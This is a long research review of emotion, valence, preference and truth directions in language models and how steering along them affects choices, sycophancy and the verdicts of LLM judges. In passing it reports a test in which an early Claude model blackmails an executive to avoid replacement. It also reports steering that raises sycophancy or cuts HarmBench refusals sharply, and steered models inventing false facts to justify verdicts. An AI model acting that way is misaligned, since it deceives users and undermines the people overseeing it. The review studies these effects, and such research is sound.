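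These correlations can't separate pleasantness from ethics, because many of the popular activities are kind and many of the unpopular ones are wrong. Steering gives better evidence of a causal effect. The researchers added an emotion vector while Claude read 32 of the activities, but not while it read the other 32. The "blissful" vector raised the average rating of the steered activities by 212 points, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, these changes would turn a 50% chance of winning a comparison into about 77% and 15%, respectively. Across 35 vectors, those that correlated most strongly with preference also tended to change it most (r = 0.85).

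Other researchers report directions for preference (the preference vector) and for whether an attempt is likely to succeed (the value axis). These may or may not be the same signal as valence.

### Replications in open-weight models

In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated these tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller model with public weights. The emotion vectors again responded to situations that did not name an emotion, matching the intended one in 9 of 12 scenarios. They also predicted the model's preferences about as well as they did in Claude, with a correlation of −0.71 for "hostile".

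Steering had the opposite effect in Llama. Vectors associated with preferred activities lowered the ratings of the activities they were added to, and the correlation was −0.962, compared with 0.85 in Claude. Hong's explanation is that positive steering made Llama reject unsafe and unpleasant activities more firmly, and that this outweighed the gains for helpful ones. An earlier, smaller run without the unsafe and misaligned activities had given the expected positive correlation.

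If Hong is right, adding positive valence can push a model's ratings of good and bad options further apart rather than simply raising them all. In an evaluator, that would look like more decisive grading.

However, the effects in Llama were tiny. Steering with "content" lowered ratings by 4.6 points on average, which would reduce a 50% chance of winning to 49.3%. Hong also steered at a single layer, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered at several. Emotion vectors differ largely along one line, so a single small side effect that varied along that line could by itself produce the near-perfect correlation.

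Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, studied a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The valence axis appeared there too and correlated with human ratings at 0.72. The correlation for arousal reached 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Much of the arrangement of emotions was already present in the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its layers process them. Part of the valence structure therefore comes from associations between words and exists before preference training.

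### Emotion vectors and sycophancy

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that emotion vectors affect sycophancy. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that activating the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors made Claude agree with inaccurate statements. Suppressing positive vectors reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher.

This trade-off suggests that the vectors control how warmly the model treats the user, and that accuracy depends on something else. Suppose the user has designed a footbridge that can't carry its load. A sycophantic model might praise the design and a harsh one might insult the designer, both without checking the load. Similarly, a developer who removed warmth from an evaluator could make it favour rudeness.

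Other behaviours depend on the particular emotion. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes tests in which an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, but so did reducing the "nervous" vector. Both emotions are negative, so valence alone would not predict both results.

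Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found that arousal affected sycophancy more than valence did. They derived an axis for each in three open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Raising arousal increased sycophancy almost steadily and lowering it reduced sycophancy, while the effects of valence were less consistent. Steering along random directions changed little. The arousal result is hard to reconcile with the result for "calm" in Claude, since calm is a low-arousal state. The models and tests differ, so both findings may be correct, but the link between valence and sycophancy is not settled even for models that write answers.

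Sun and colleagues propose that steering works partly through individual words, a mechanism they call lexical mediation. Words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "can't", lie in a different part of the valence-arousal plane from words typical of compliance, such as "sure". Steering could therefore make the model more likely to open with "sure", and the rest of the answer would follow from that opening, without changing how the model assesses the request. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, raising arousal cut the refusal rate from 87% to 5%.

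The same problem could arise with LLM judges. Verdicts such as "excellent" and "poor" are positive and negative words, so valence steering might change a judge's verdict by changing which words it tends to produce. It would be better to test a judge that answers with a letter.

### Choosing between meaningless zones

Berg and Kaiser designed an experiment to remove the influence of words. They tell a model that it is in, say, "Zone K7", and it writes a few sentences about its experience there. Over 12 turns, the model describes two such zones six times each. They steer it along the valence direction during one zone's turns, then switch the steering off and ask which zone it would like to continue in.

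Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, but it also made its descriptions of that zone more pleasant. With negative steering, one model wrote of crushing silence and flickering lights. The descriptions alone also affected the choice, since the model still tended to choose the zone with the nicer descriptions when the researchers ran the same transcripts through it again without steering.

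In the second version, the model writes all its descriptions without steering. The researchers then run the finished transcript through the model again and steer it only while it processes the turns about one zone. This changes the intermediate results that the model stores for each token in its key-value cache and uses to produce later tokens. The text is identical in every condition, and only these stored results differ. The model still favoured the positively steered zone, and the effect grew with the strength of the steering.

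In one session with OLMo-2-32B, steering raised the difference in log probability between the two zone names from 1.78 to 3.53. This increased the probability of choosing the steered zone over the other from about 86% to 97%, so the model favored that zone with or without steering.

Several checks support the view that valence causes the effect. Random directions had much smaller effects in most models, as did directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow, which the researchers built in the same general way as the valence direction. When they asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it, which suggests that positive steering did more than make the model more likely to output the zone's name.

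The researchers also tried weaker steering in three of the models, and in each one they could still detect an effect at one thirty-second of full strength. For OLMo-2-32B, that is about 1% of the typical size of an activation.

Two of the seven models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, showed no robust effect on the original question. When the researchers combined the "continue" and "avoid" questions, valence had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. But in Qwen3-32B the effect came entirely from the "avoid" question, and in Gemma-3-27B it shrank at the largest doses. A model can evidently have a valence direction that doesn't consistently affect its choices.

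The researchers also changed who visited the zones. In three models, steering during passages about a visitor called Maya affected the model's own choice about as much as steering during passages about the model's own visits. It also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had visited neither zone. The steering seems to have marked the zone as good or bad for anyone. A valence-driven evaluator would need a similar lasting mark on an item to influence later decisions about it.

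Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at successive stages of training to find out when this behaviour arises. The effect was close to zero in the base model and still small after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Most of it appeared during DPO. The valence direction hardly changed over training, with a cosine of 0.995 between the base model's direction and the final model's, so DPO seems to have taught the model to act on a signal it already had.

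Berg and Kaiser suggest that the model learns during DPO to associate positive representations with preferred outputs. Reward models learn from the same kind of preference pairs, so they might learn a similar association. This is a conjecture, because the evidence comes from one family of models and DPO trains a model to write preferred answers rather than to score them.

### Is valence one symmetrical direction?

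Subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives a single direction whether or not valence has that structure. If h₀ is the average for neutral passages, then

h₊ − h₋ = (h₊ − h₀) + (h₀ − h₋)

Subtracting the negative representation from the positive one adds together two steps, one from negative to neutral and one from neutral to positive. If the steps point the same way, bad is the opposite of good, but if they don't, the subtraction hides the difference in direction. Suppose neutral is at (0, 0), positive at (4, 3) and negative at (−4, 3). The step from negative to neutral is (4, −3) and the step from neutral to positive is (4, 3), so their cosine is only 0.28. The subtraction gives (8, 0), which loses the second coordinate.

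Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a bend of roughly this kind. They had Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct name the emotion in Reddit comments, then trained a classifier on the models' activations to distinguish each pair of emotions. The more accurate the classifier, the further apart they placed the two emotions on a map. The maps were V-shaped, with neutral near the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other.

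Human ratings of emotion words form a similar V shape, because very pleasant and very unpleasant states both tend to be intense. The V is therefore compatible with one left-to-right valence direction plus a separate direction for intensity. Choi and Weber conclude that the curvature is modest and that straight lines approximate it well. However, the models named the right emotion for only about 14% to 21% of comments, and the maps use only those comments.

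Choi and Weber found a sharper asymmetry when they steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct as it wrote single sentences. Three people rated the sentences for coherence from 1 to 10, and those steered towards joy scored 8.45, while those steered towards anger scored 2.43. About 40% of the recognisable words in the angry sentences were expletives. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that positive and negative steering changed the tone of their models' text by almost equal amounts, +0.75 and −0.73 on a five-point scale. Anger is only one negative emotion, and an intense one, so the loss of coherence may not apply to negative valence in general. But if negative steering lowered an evaluator's scores, researchers would first have to check that the evaluator could still grade at all.

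Positive and negative valence may also affect a model at different depths. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) studied how three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters responded to users' news. One example had three versions, in which the user was accepted by a PhD programme, was rejected by it, or received an email about it. Venkatesh copied activations from the good-news or bad-news run into the neutral run, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the model's tendency to reply with words like "congratulations". The effect of good news typically peaked 53% to 66% of the way through the model, and the effect of bad news at 14% to 27%. One possible reason for the earlier peak is that a word like "rejected" is easy to recognise without much context.

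There are reasons to doubt this result. The score compares congratulatory words with a supposedly negative list of mostly neutral words: "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". A low score may indicate a lack of enthusiasm rather than a negative response. Venkatesh also defines the peak as the layer with the maximum effect, but doesn't say whether a large fall in the score counts. If it doesn't, the "peak" for bad news could be the layer where copying the activations lowered the score least. Steering along the bad-news direction gave inconsistent results, and in the Llama model it had the opposite of the intended effect.

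*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found the opposite order using a different measure, the layer at which emotion words become readable from a model's activations. In a 27-billion-parameter model, positive words became readable one to two layers before negative ones, both before and after instruction tuning. Negative words had the advantage in later layers. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because the layer at which researchers can read a word need not be the layer that determines the reply. But together they give little support to a general rule that models process negative content first.

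Models can respond differently to positive and negative steering even when the steering is symmetrical. Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B tools to apply and remove steering. It removed full-strength negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 4% to 5% for positive steering and about 7% for random directions. It showed no clear tendency to apply positive steering to itself. An evaluator could similarly penalise negative valence without rewarding positive valence, which would fit the tendency of LLM judges to mark down sad answers much more than cheerful ones. Experiments on evaluators should therefore report results for positive and negative valence separately.

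### From choosing to grading

The zones in Berg and Kaiser's experiment had no relevant differences, so even a weak valence signal could determine which one was chosen. A judge comparing two proofs has much more information to use, so a valence signal of the same strength might not change its verdict. The effect may also depend on the question. Asking Claude which activity it would prefer invites it to use any signal that marks an activity as appealing, but asking a judge which proof is valid may not invite it to use that signal.

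These experiments apply less directly to reward models, because none of them measured how sensitive a reward head is to valence. It is also unclear what a valence reading would mean at the point where the head takes its input. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly reflect the current text or the text about to come. Readings taken just before Claude replied predicted the emotional tone of its reply better (r = 0.87) than readings taken at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). A reward model scores a finished answer, with no reply to come, so a reading there might reflect the answer's closing words, the events it describes, or very little.

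Researchers could adapt the fixed-text experiment to a judge. They would give the judge two answers, steer it only while it processes one of them, and ask which is correct, swapping the labels A and B between runs. If positive steering made the judge more likely to call that answer correct, valence would be affecting its judgement of truth as well as its preferences. This effect would be less surprising if models use one direction to represent both what is good and what is true, as the proposed Valence-Assent Axis implies.

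## Do models use one axis for what is good and what is true?

If a model used the same internal signal for what is good and what is true, an LLM judge could accept a wrong answer because it sounded pleasant. In 2025, researchers reported such a signal in eight open-weight models and named it the Valence-Assent Axis, where "assent" means accepting a claim. When they steered a model along this axis, it supported different opinions, read news headlines as more positive or more negative, and accepted false claims, often inventing reasons for its new verdict.

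The evidence that these judgments share a signal is fairly strong. It is much less clear that the signal is valence, because it may only reflect that a model is about to answer yes. All eight models answered questions or gave opinions, and none graded another model's answers.

### How the researchers found the axis

The researchers started with 175 statements of opinion on 40 topics, such as whether abortion should be legal. In one version of the task, the model answered A if it supported the statement and B if it opposed it. In another, it rated its support from 0 to 9. The researchers selected 134 of the statements to roughly balance support and opposition, and for these they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered.

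They then took the first principal component of these activations, the line along which they varied most. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model they studied most closely, this component accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and one end of it corresponded to support. A second component seemed to track how strong the opinion was. To choose a layer, they looked for layers where the A/B and 0–9 versions gave similar first components. These lay between 42% and 74% of the way through the models.

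Berg and Kaiser contrasted pleasant passages with unpleasant ones, but these researchers did not use labels for which statements were pleasant in their analysis. When a model is about to choose between two answers, the largest source of variation may well be the choice itself.

The researchers built two more axes in the same way for comparison. For valence, the model classified single words as "Positive" or "Negative". For truth, it classified 100 claims about the order of letters, for example that "a" comes before "b", as "right" or "wrong". They then checked where the same activations fell along each axis. In Qwen2.5-14B, positions on the opinion axis correlated at 0.964 with positions on the valence axis and at 0.995 with positions on the truth axis. A similar test with 1,000 simple sums, half of them wrong, gave a correlation of 0.988.

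Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. When the researchers steered the models towards support, all eight models rated news headlines as more positive, whether they answered with the letters M and N or with a number from 0 to 9. The headlines are a fairer test than the opinions because the researchers had limited the steering to strengths at which support for the opinions rose steadily, which guaranteed a smooth effect on opinions.

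In another test, the prompt was a meaningless string of Xs followed by a choice between two words. Eighty pairs contrasted a positive word with a negative one, such as "happy" and "sad" or "correct" and "incorrect". Another 20 pairs were neutral, such as "banana" and "apple". Steering made the model more likely to choose the positive word, but had no significant effect on its choices in the neutral pairs.

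### Steered reasoning that justifies a false verdict

Some experiments had the models write out their reasoning. In one, the model had to judge the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote that "i" comes after "h" and correctly rejected the claim. With strong steering towards assent, it falsely wrote that "i" comes before "h" and validly inferred from this that "ice" comes before "house".

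Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong verdict in a different way. At full strength, it correctly wrote that "h" comes before "i" in the alphabet and that no further comparison was necessary, but still answered "right".

The researchers counted such cases by having another model, DeepSeek R1, score whether the facts in the reasoning were correct and whether the answer followed from them. Its scores agreed well with those of two human experts on a sample of 120 responses. The four main categories were as follows.

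| Category | Facts in the reasoning | Relation to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | Correct | The answer follows |
| Coherent hallucination | Wrong | The answer follows |
| Contradictory reasoning | Correct | The reasoning contradicts the answer |
| Incoherent hallucination | Wrong | The reasoning contradicts the answer |

Qwen2.5-14B moved through several of these when asked whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. It first wrote that about 43% do and answered yes. With slight steering towards "no", it gave the same 43% and noted that this was well above 20%, but still answered no. With somewhat stronger steering, it gave a figure of 40% and wrote that this did not exceed 20% if one counted only valid passports. At full strength, it wrote that fewer than 20% of Americans have one. Its answer changed first, and the facts it stated later changed to fit. Mistral-7B did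 not follow this order. The weakest steering towards "yes" raised its figure from 16% to 65%.

Across all the factual questions, steering at full strength against the correct answer multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination, relative to sound reasoning, by about 19 (a log-odds coefficient of 2.97). The researchers call this the subordination of reasoning, meaning that the model builds a rationale for a verdict it has already reached. But steering also made the reasoning less coherent, multiplying the odds of incoherent hallucinations by about 18 and of contradictory reasoning by about 15.

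General confusion can't fully explain these estimates. They compare steering against the truth with steering towards it, so equal confusion in both directions would give a factor near 1.

Coherent hallucinations became more common in all eight models, and the effect was no weaker in the larger ones. The evidence on alphabetical order is narrower because it comes from only four models, all from the Qwen2.5 family. The researchers left out the other four, which scored below 80% on this task without steering. Each of the two tasks used only 30 questions or word pairs.

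Steering a model toward assent makes it more willing to accept whatever claim is in the prompt, true or false, so the axis doesn't run from falsehood to truth. For example, Qwen2.5-7B got the "ice" question wrong without steering and right when steered away from assent.

### Valence, or the coming answer?

A simpler interpretation is that the axis represents "yes". The researchers read it at the token where the model was about to decide, and supporting an opinion, calling a headline positive and calling a claim right are all ways of saying yes. A "yes" direction could therefore produce most of the results without representing anything as pleasant.

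A direction in a model's activations can predict its yes-or-no answer before it begins to reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they calculated a direction by taking activations from just before the reasoning began and subtracting the average for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers. On three of the tasks, this direction usually predicted the final answer with high accuracy. It was less accurate on logical deduction, where the models needed to reason to find the answer.

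When Cox and colleagues steered along these directions, the models often changed their answers and invented support for them. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then judged a statement about him plausible. In other cases, the models gave true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The Valence-Assent researchers found the same failures, but Cox and colleagues weren't looking for valence. In one of their tasks, "yes" meant that a statement contained an anachronism, so it wasn't a favorable judgment.

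Cox and colleagues also steered by the same amount at right angles to each direction, which flipped fewer answers, especially in the larger models. But in a model trained to reason at length, both kinds of steering flipped few answers. Steering may therefore change the verdicts of current reasoning models less easily than results from older chat models suggest.

The first of two replies to this objection is that the response formats varied. A direction that only made the token "A" more likely would not also raise ratings on a scale from 0 to 9 or make a model write "right". This rules out a preference for particular tokens, but the direction could still favor affirmative answers in every format.

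The word pairs answer this objection better, because a model can't answer "happy or sad?" with "yes". If steering makes a model choose "happy", the axis must involve something like valence. However, the list also includes "true" and "false", "correct" and "incorrect", and "support" and "oppose", and a direction for assent could favour the first word in each of these pairs. An effect on "relaxed" and "tense" alone would be stronger evidence of valence. The words for the valence axis came from the same list, so that axis may partly measure truth and agreement too, which would help explain its high correlation with the other axes.

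The neutral pairs are a weaker control than they seem. Neither "banana" nor "apple" is the positive option, so which one counts as first is arbitrary. If steering favoured the first word in half the pairs and the second in the other half, the average effect would be close to zero even though every choice had changed.

The researchers also compared the axis with the models' own answers about letter order. They measured how well positions along the axis separated the claims a model called right from those it called wrong, and how well they separated claims that were actually right from those that were actually wrong. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

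| Model | Share of answers correct | Separation of the model's own answers | Separation of true and false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 0.94 | 1.00 |

In Mistral and Gemma, the axis tracked the model's upcoming answer much better than it tracked the truth, which favours the coming-answer interpretation. But Qwen2.5-72B showed the opposite pattern, and even in Mistral the axis separated true from false claims far better than the model's answers did. The axis seems to contain some information about correctness that the model's answers don't always reflect.

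A single direction is also unlikely to control every yes-or-no decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that researchers could read a model's decision to call an external tool before it began to reason, and could change the decision by steering. When they steered along a true/false direction taken from a logic task, none of the decisions changed. This result is still compatible with a Valence-Assent Axis, whose proposers expect it to matter only when a model has to take a stance.

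### Why a correlation of 0.995 doesn't mean the directions are the same

The study's supplement also compares the directions of the opinion and truth axes by correlating the entries of one vector with those of the other, which gives roughly the cosine of the angle between them. These correlations are much lower than 0.995, which suggests that the two axes are not a single direction.

| Model | Valence: positions | Valence: directions | Truth: positions | Truth: directions |
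|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 |

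Both sets of figures can be right because they measure different things. For two directions a and b, the correlation between positions is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Variation that the two directions share can dominate the result.

Suppose that activations have two coordinates that vary independently, with a variance of 100 in the first and 1 in the second. The directions a = (2, 1) and b = (2, −1) have a cosine of (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6, so they are 53 degrees apart. Yet the activations' positions along a and b are almost identical, with a correlation of (400 − 1)/(400 + 1), or 0.995. If the first coordinate also had a variance of 1, the correlation would fall to 0.6.

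The first coordinate could be the difference between accepting and rejecting a claim. A set of statements split evenly between the two would vary a lot along it. But if a judge is comparing two answers that both look acceptable, the answers would differ little along this coordinate, and the valence and truth axes could give quite different readings.

The opinion and valence axes in Qwen2.5-14B have a cosine of 0.556. This overlap is real, since random directions would be almost perpendicular, but only about 31% of the squared length of one vector lies along the other (0.556² ≈ 0.31). Removing the opinion axis would therefore leave most of the valence axis in place.

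In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect truth in one kind of material and tested them on another. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred, while the covariance-weighted formula above explained 98%. The correlation between positions is therefore the better guide to whether a monitor will work on new data. The directions themselves also matter for steering or nulling, because the intervention changes the part they don't share.

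### Earlier work on truth directions

The idea that models have a direction for truth predates the Valence-Assent Axis. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied LLaMA-2 models using simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto" to make the statement true, then copied activations from the true version into the false one to see which ones changed the model's answer.

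Three groups of activations mattered. The first was at the name of the city. The second was at the end of the statement, where the model seemed to store whether the statement was true. The third was at the end of the prompt, where the activations already encoded the "TRUE" or "FALSE" that the model was about to write. Marks and Tegmark looked for their truth direction in the second group, to avoid just reading off the model's answer. The Valence-Assent paper measured activations at the end of the prompt, but at a middle layer, where the answer may still have been forming.

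Marks and Tegmark found that adding a truth direction could make a model treat false statements as true. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction found using statements about cities moved the model's verdict on false Spanish translations 77% of the way to its verdict on true ones. But a direction that separated likely from unlikely endings in text unrelated to facts moved it 70% of the way, even though that direction was poor at separating true statements from false ones in general. Steering along a direction can therefore change a model's verdicts about truth even if the direction represents something else, and this could also be the case for the Valence-Assent Axis.

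The probes did pick up more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well the words alone could distinguish true statements from false ones, and on most datasets the result was close to chance. A classifier given only the words and trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.50 on negated Spanish translations, where Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99.

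Negation was a recurring difficulty. A probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" often failed on "Paris is not in France". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation in 2024. They found two directions, a general one (g) that separates true from false whatever the wording, and another (p) that reverses when the statement contains a "not". The direction from false to true is then

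g + p for affirmative statements, and g − p for negated ones.

If g and p are equally strong and at right angles, these two sums are at right angles as well, and a probe trained on one kind of statement is useless on the other. ("Polarity" in this research means whether a sentence contains a negation. It has nothing to do with pleasantness.)

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that this picture holds at only one stage of a model's processing. In Llama-3.1-8B, p dominated in the early layers and g in the middle layers. The two were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied. Probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 classified negated ones almost exactly backwards.

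The letter claims and sums in the Valence-Assent study contain no negations, so they can't show whether its truth axis would still track truth in negated claims. In these tasks, every true claim is also one the model should accept.

Poulis and colleagues also compared a model's truth direction when it merely reads a statement with its truth direction when it is asked whether the statement is correct. For simple facts, the two were almost perpendicular. The directions for different ways of asking were very similar. Asking for a verdict seems to move the model into a different state. The Valence-Assent paper always asked for one, so its axis may describe how models give verdicts rather than how they store facts. How models give verdicts is arguably more relevant to a judge.

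Truth directions may arise because they help a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained a very small model on data in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true from false, because telling the two kinds of text apart helped it predict what came next. The Valence-Assent paper suggests that its axis may have a similar origin, since human writing also links truth, approval and agreement. This remains a guess, because the paper studied only instruction-tuned models.

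### How far do goodness and truth overlap?

Other experiments support a partial overlap. Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. For ethics, the "true" examples described acceptable behaviour, such as giving a jury correct information. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, so acceptable acts and accurate statements share some internal representation in the model. The preference vector, which researchers fit to a model's choices between tasks, also separates true from false statements.

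The same probes scored about 0.55, barely above chance, at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on every kind of material did detect them, so a general direction exists. But when Ying and colleagues steered a smaller model along the general direction, its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones fell slightly, while most directions specific to one kind of material raised it slightly. The model may therefore not use the general direction.

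Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, studied a task closer to grading. They asked general language models to rate the grammar of sentences whose moral content varied independently of their grammar. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05), but for Qwen2.5-7B the correlation was 0.46. Moral content affected the grammar ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop received −3.77 for grammar, while one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages received 9.29.

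Moral content influenced grammar ratings, but grammatical errors had almost no influence on moral ratings. If both ratings came from one shared signal, the errors should have affected moral ratings too. A moral signal that affects some other judgments fits the one-input hypothesis better. The closed-weight models that Cho and colleagues tested showed no effect of moral content on grammar ratings.

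Moral content also affected ratings of economic value, including in some closed models such as GPT-5.4 nano. That test is harder to interpret because the objects whose prices varied were background details. One example was a watch on a nurse's wrist in a sentence about donating a kidney, where a model could reasonably rate the kidney as worth more than the watch.

Cho and colleagues report that they repaired the confusion by reversing the component along the morality direction. They subtracted the component twice because subtracting it once, which would only remove it, had not given reliable results in their checks. This shows that the moral signal can affect the ratings, but not what the ratings would be without it.

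### What the axis would predict for a judge

The Valence-Assent study used an LLM judge to classify reasoning, but it did not test whether the axis affects how models grade answers. If the axis operates in a judge, steering towards assent should make the judge accept more answers as correct, including wrong ones. A steered judge that writes an explanation before grading should sometimes invent a fact to support its grade. Someone who checks grades by reading the explanations might miss these errors, though they would notice when an explanation contradicts its grade.

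Pairwise judging should be less vulnerable, because the judge chooses between two answers rather than accepting or rejecting a claim, and a general increase in its tendency to agree would help both answers.

Reversing the question would help separate valence from agreement. Suppose researchers steer a judge towards the positive end of the axis and ask, "Is this proof correct?" Under either interpretation, the judge should answer "yes" more often. If they instead ask, "Does this proof contain an error?", a valence signal that made the proof seem good should produce more "no" answers, while an agreement signal should still produce more "yes" answers. Berg and Kaiser made a similar change when they asked models which zone they would rather avoid, and the effect of their valence direction reversed, as expected of a valence signal.

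The two interpretations also imply different risks in ordinary use. If the axis encodes valence, a cheerful tone could make a wrong answer look correct to the judge without anyone steering the model. If it encodes agreement, tone might not matter but leading questions would, so a developer who asked "Is this answer correct?" could get more lenient grades than one who asked the judge to find mistakes. Neither interpretation would easily explain the type-specific biases researchers have found inside judges.

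Most of this evidence also comes from short, simple claims, whereas judges often grade long answers. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions generalized well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on one-step arithmetic did much worse on expressions with two or three steps. A judge checking a long proof may have no clear truth signal when it gives its verdict. A general tendency to accept answers could then affect the verdict more, or the judge could be relying on a process that no single direction captures.

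The prediction is even weaker for reward models, because they aren't asked whether they agree with a statement and don't produce answers such as "yes" or "right". Training might still tie reward to the same axis, since annotators presumably prefer answers they believe are true, but the experiments on models that answer questions can't establish this.

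## Are valence, preference and confidence the same signal?

A judge could favour an answer because the model represents it as good, because it is the answer the model would choose, or because it looks likely to succeed. One of these can be present without another. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, gives human examples. People with an addiction may strongly want something and get little pleasure from it. An anxious person may feel worse as a goal comes within reach, and a chess player can track who is winning without feeling much about it.

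Valence, preference and confidence could be separate signals in language models too. Confidence is a model's internal estimate of whether its current attempt will succeed.

In 2026, researchers reported one direction that tracks preference and another that tracks confidence. Steering along the preference direction changes which task a model chooses. Steering along the confidence direction changes how much a model doubts its own work, but doesn't make it more likely to pick an option. Confidence therefore seems at least partly separate from desirability, but the distinction between preference and valence is much less clear. The models in these experiments chose tasks, solved problems and picked words, but none graded another model's answers.

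### A direction that predicts a model's choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, showed two models pairs of tasks and had them choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real chatbot requests, competition maths problems and requests for help with something harmful. From the choices, the researchers estimated a utility for each task. The method assumes that a task's appeal varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with a spread of σ:

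P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the task with the higher average about 76% of the time.

The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the activation at the end of the prompt. The probe's direction is the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When they tested the probe on a topic excluded from its training data, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

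Developers train reward models in much the same way, but on annotators' choices between answers instead of the model's own choices between tasks. If the two kinds of choice tend to agree, a reward head could end up using something like the preference vector, but this experiment doesn't test that.

A probe could predict choices well just by recognising topics, since Gemma tends to choose creative writing and avoid harmful requests. To rule this out, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed the model's preferences. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the probe's score for tasks about cheese, and across many such prompts, changes in score correlated with changes in choice at about 0.95.

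A harsher version of this test gave Gemma an evil persona. The researchers paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote the start of a compliant answer to each, and recorded the probe's score there. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones with no persona, but 1.15 higher with the evil persona.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second probe on a text encoder, a model that turns text into a vector but doesn't choose between tasks. This probe scored harmful tasks 3.23 lower without the persona and 1.01 lower with it. The gap moved in the same direction as in the first probe and shrank by about two thirds, but it didn't change sign, so the wording of the persona prompt explains some of the shift but probably not all of it. The first probe's clean reversal also appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe in the answer. In Qwen,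 or when they read it at the end of the user's message, the gap shrank towards zero but didn't reverse.

The vector is also less flexible than the evil persona result suggests. Gilg and colleagues trained probes on one persona's choices and used them to predict another's. The predictions correlated more strongly with the preferences of the persona the probes were trained on (0.67) than with those of the persona they were meant to predict (0.43).

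### Is the preference vector a valence axis?

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, in a test limited to statements that both models reliably judged correctly. Gilg and colleagues describe the vector in a figure caption as generalising to "a general valence axis". In the main text they mostly use a more cautious term, "evaluative representation", for an internal feature that encodes how the model values an option and helps determine its choice. They call the work on the Valence-Assent Axis closely related to theirs but don't claim that the axis and the preference vector are the same direction.

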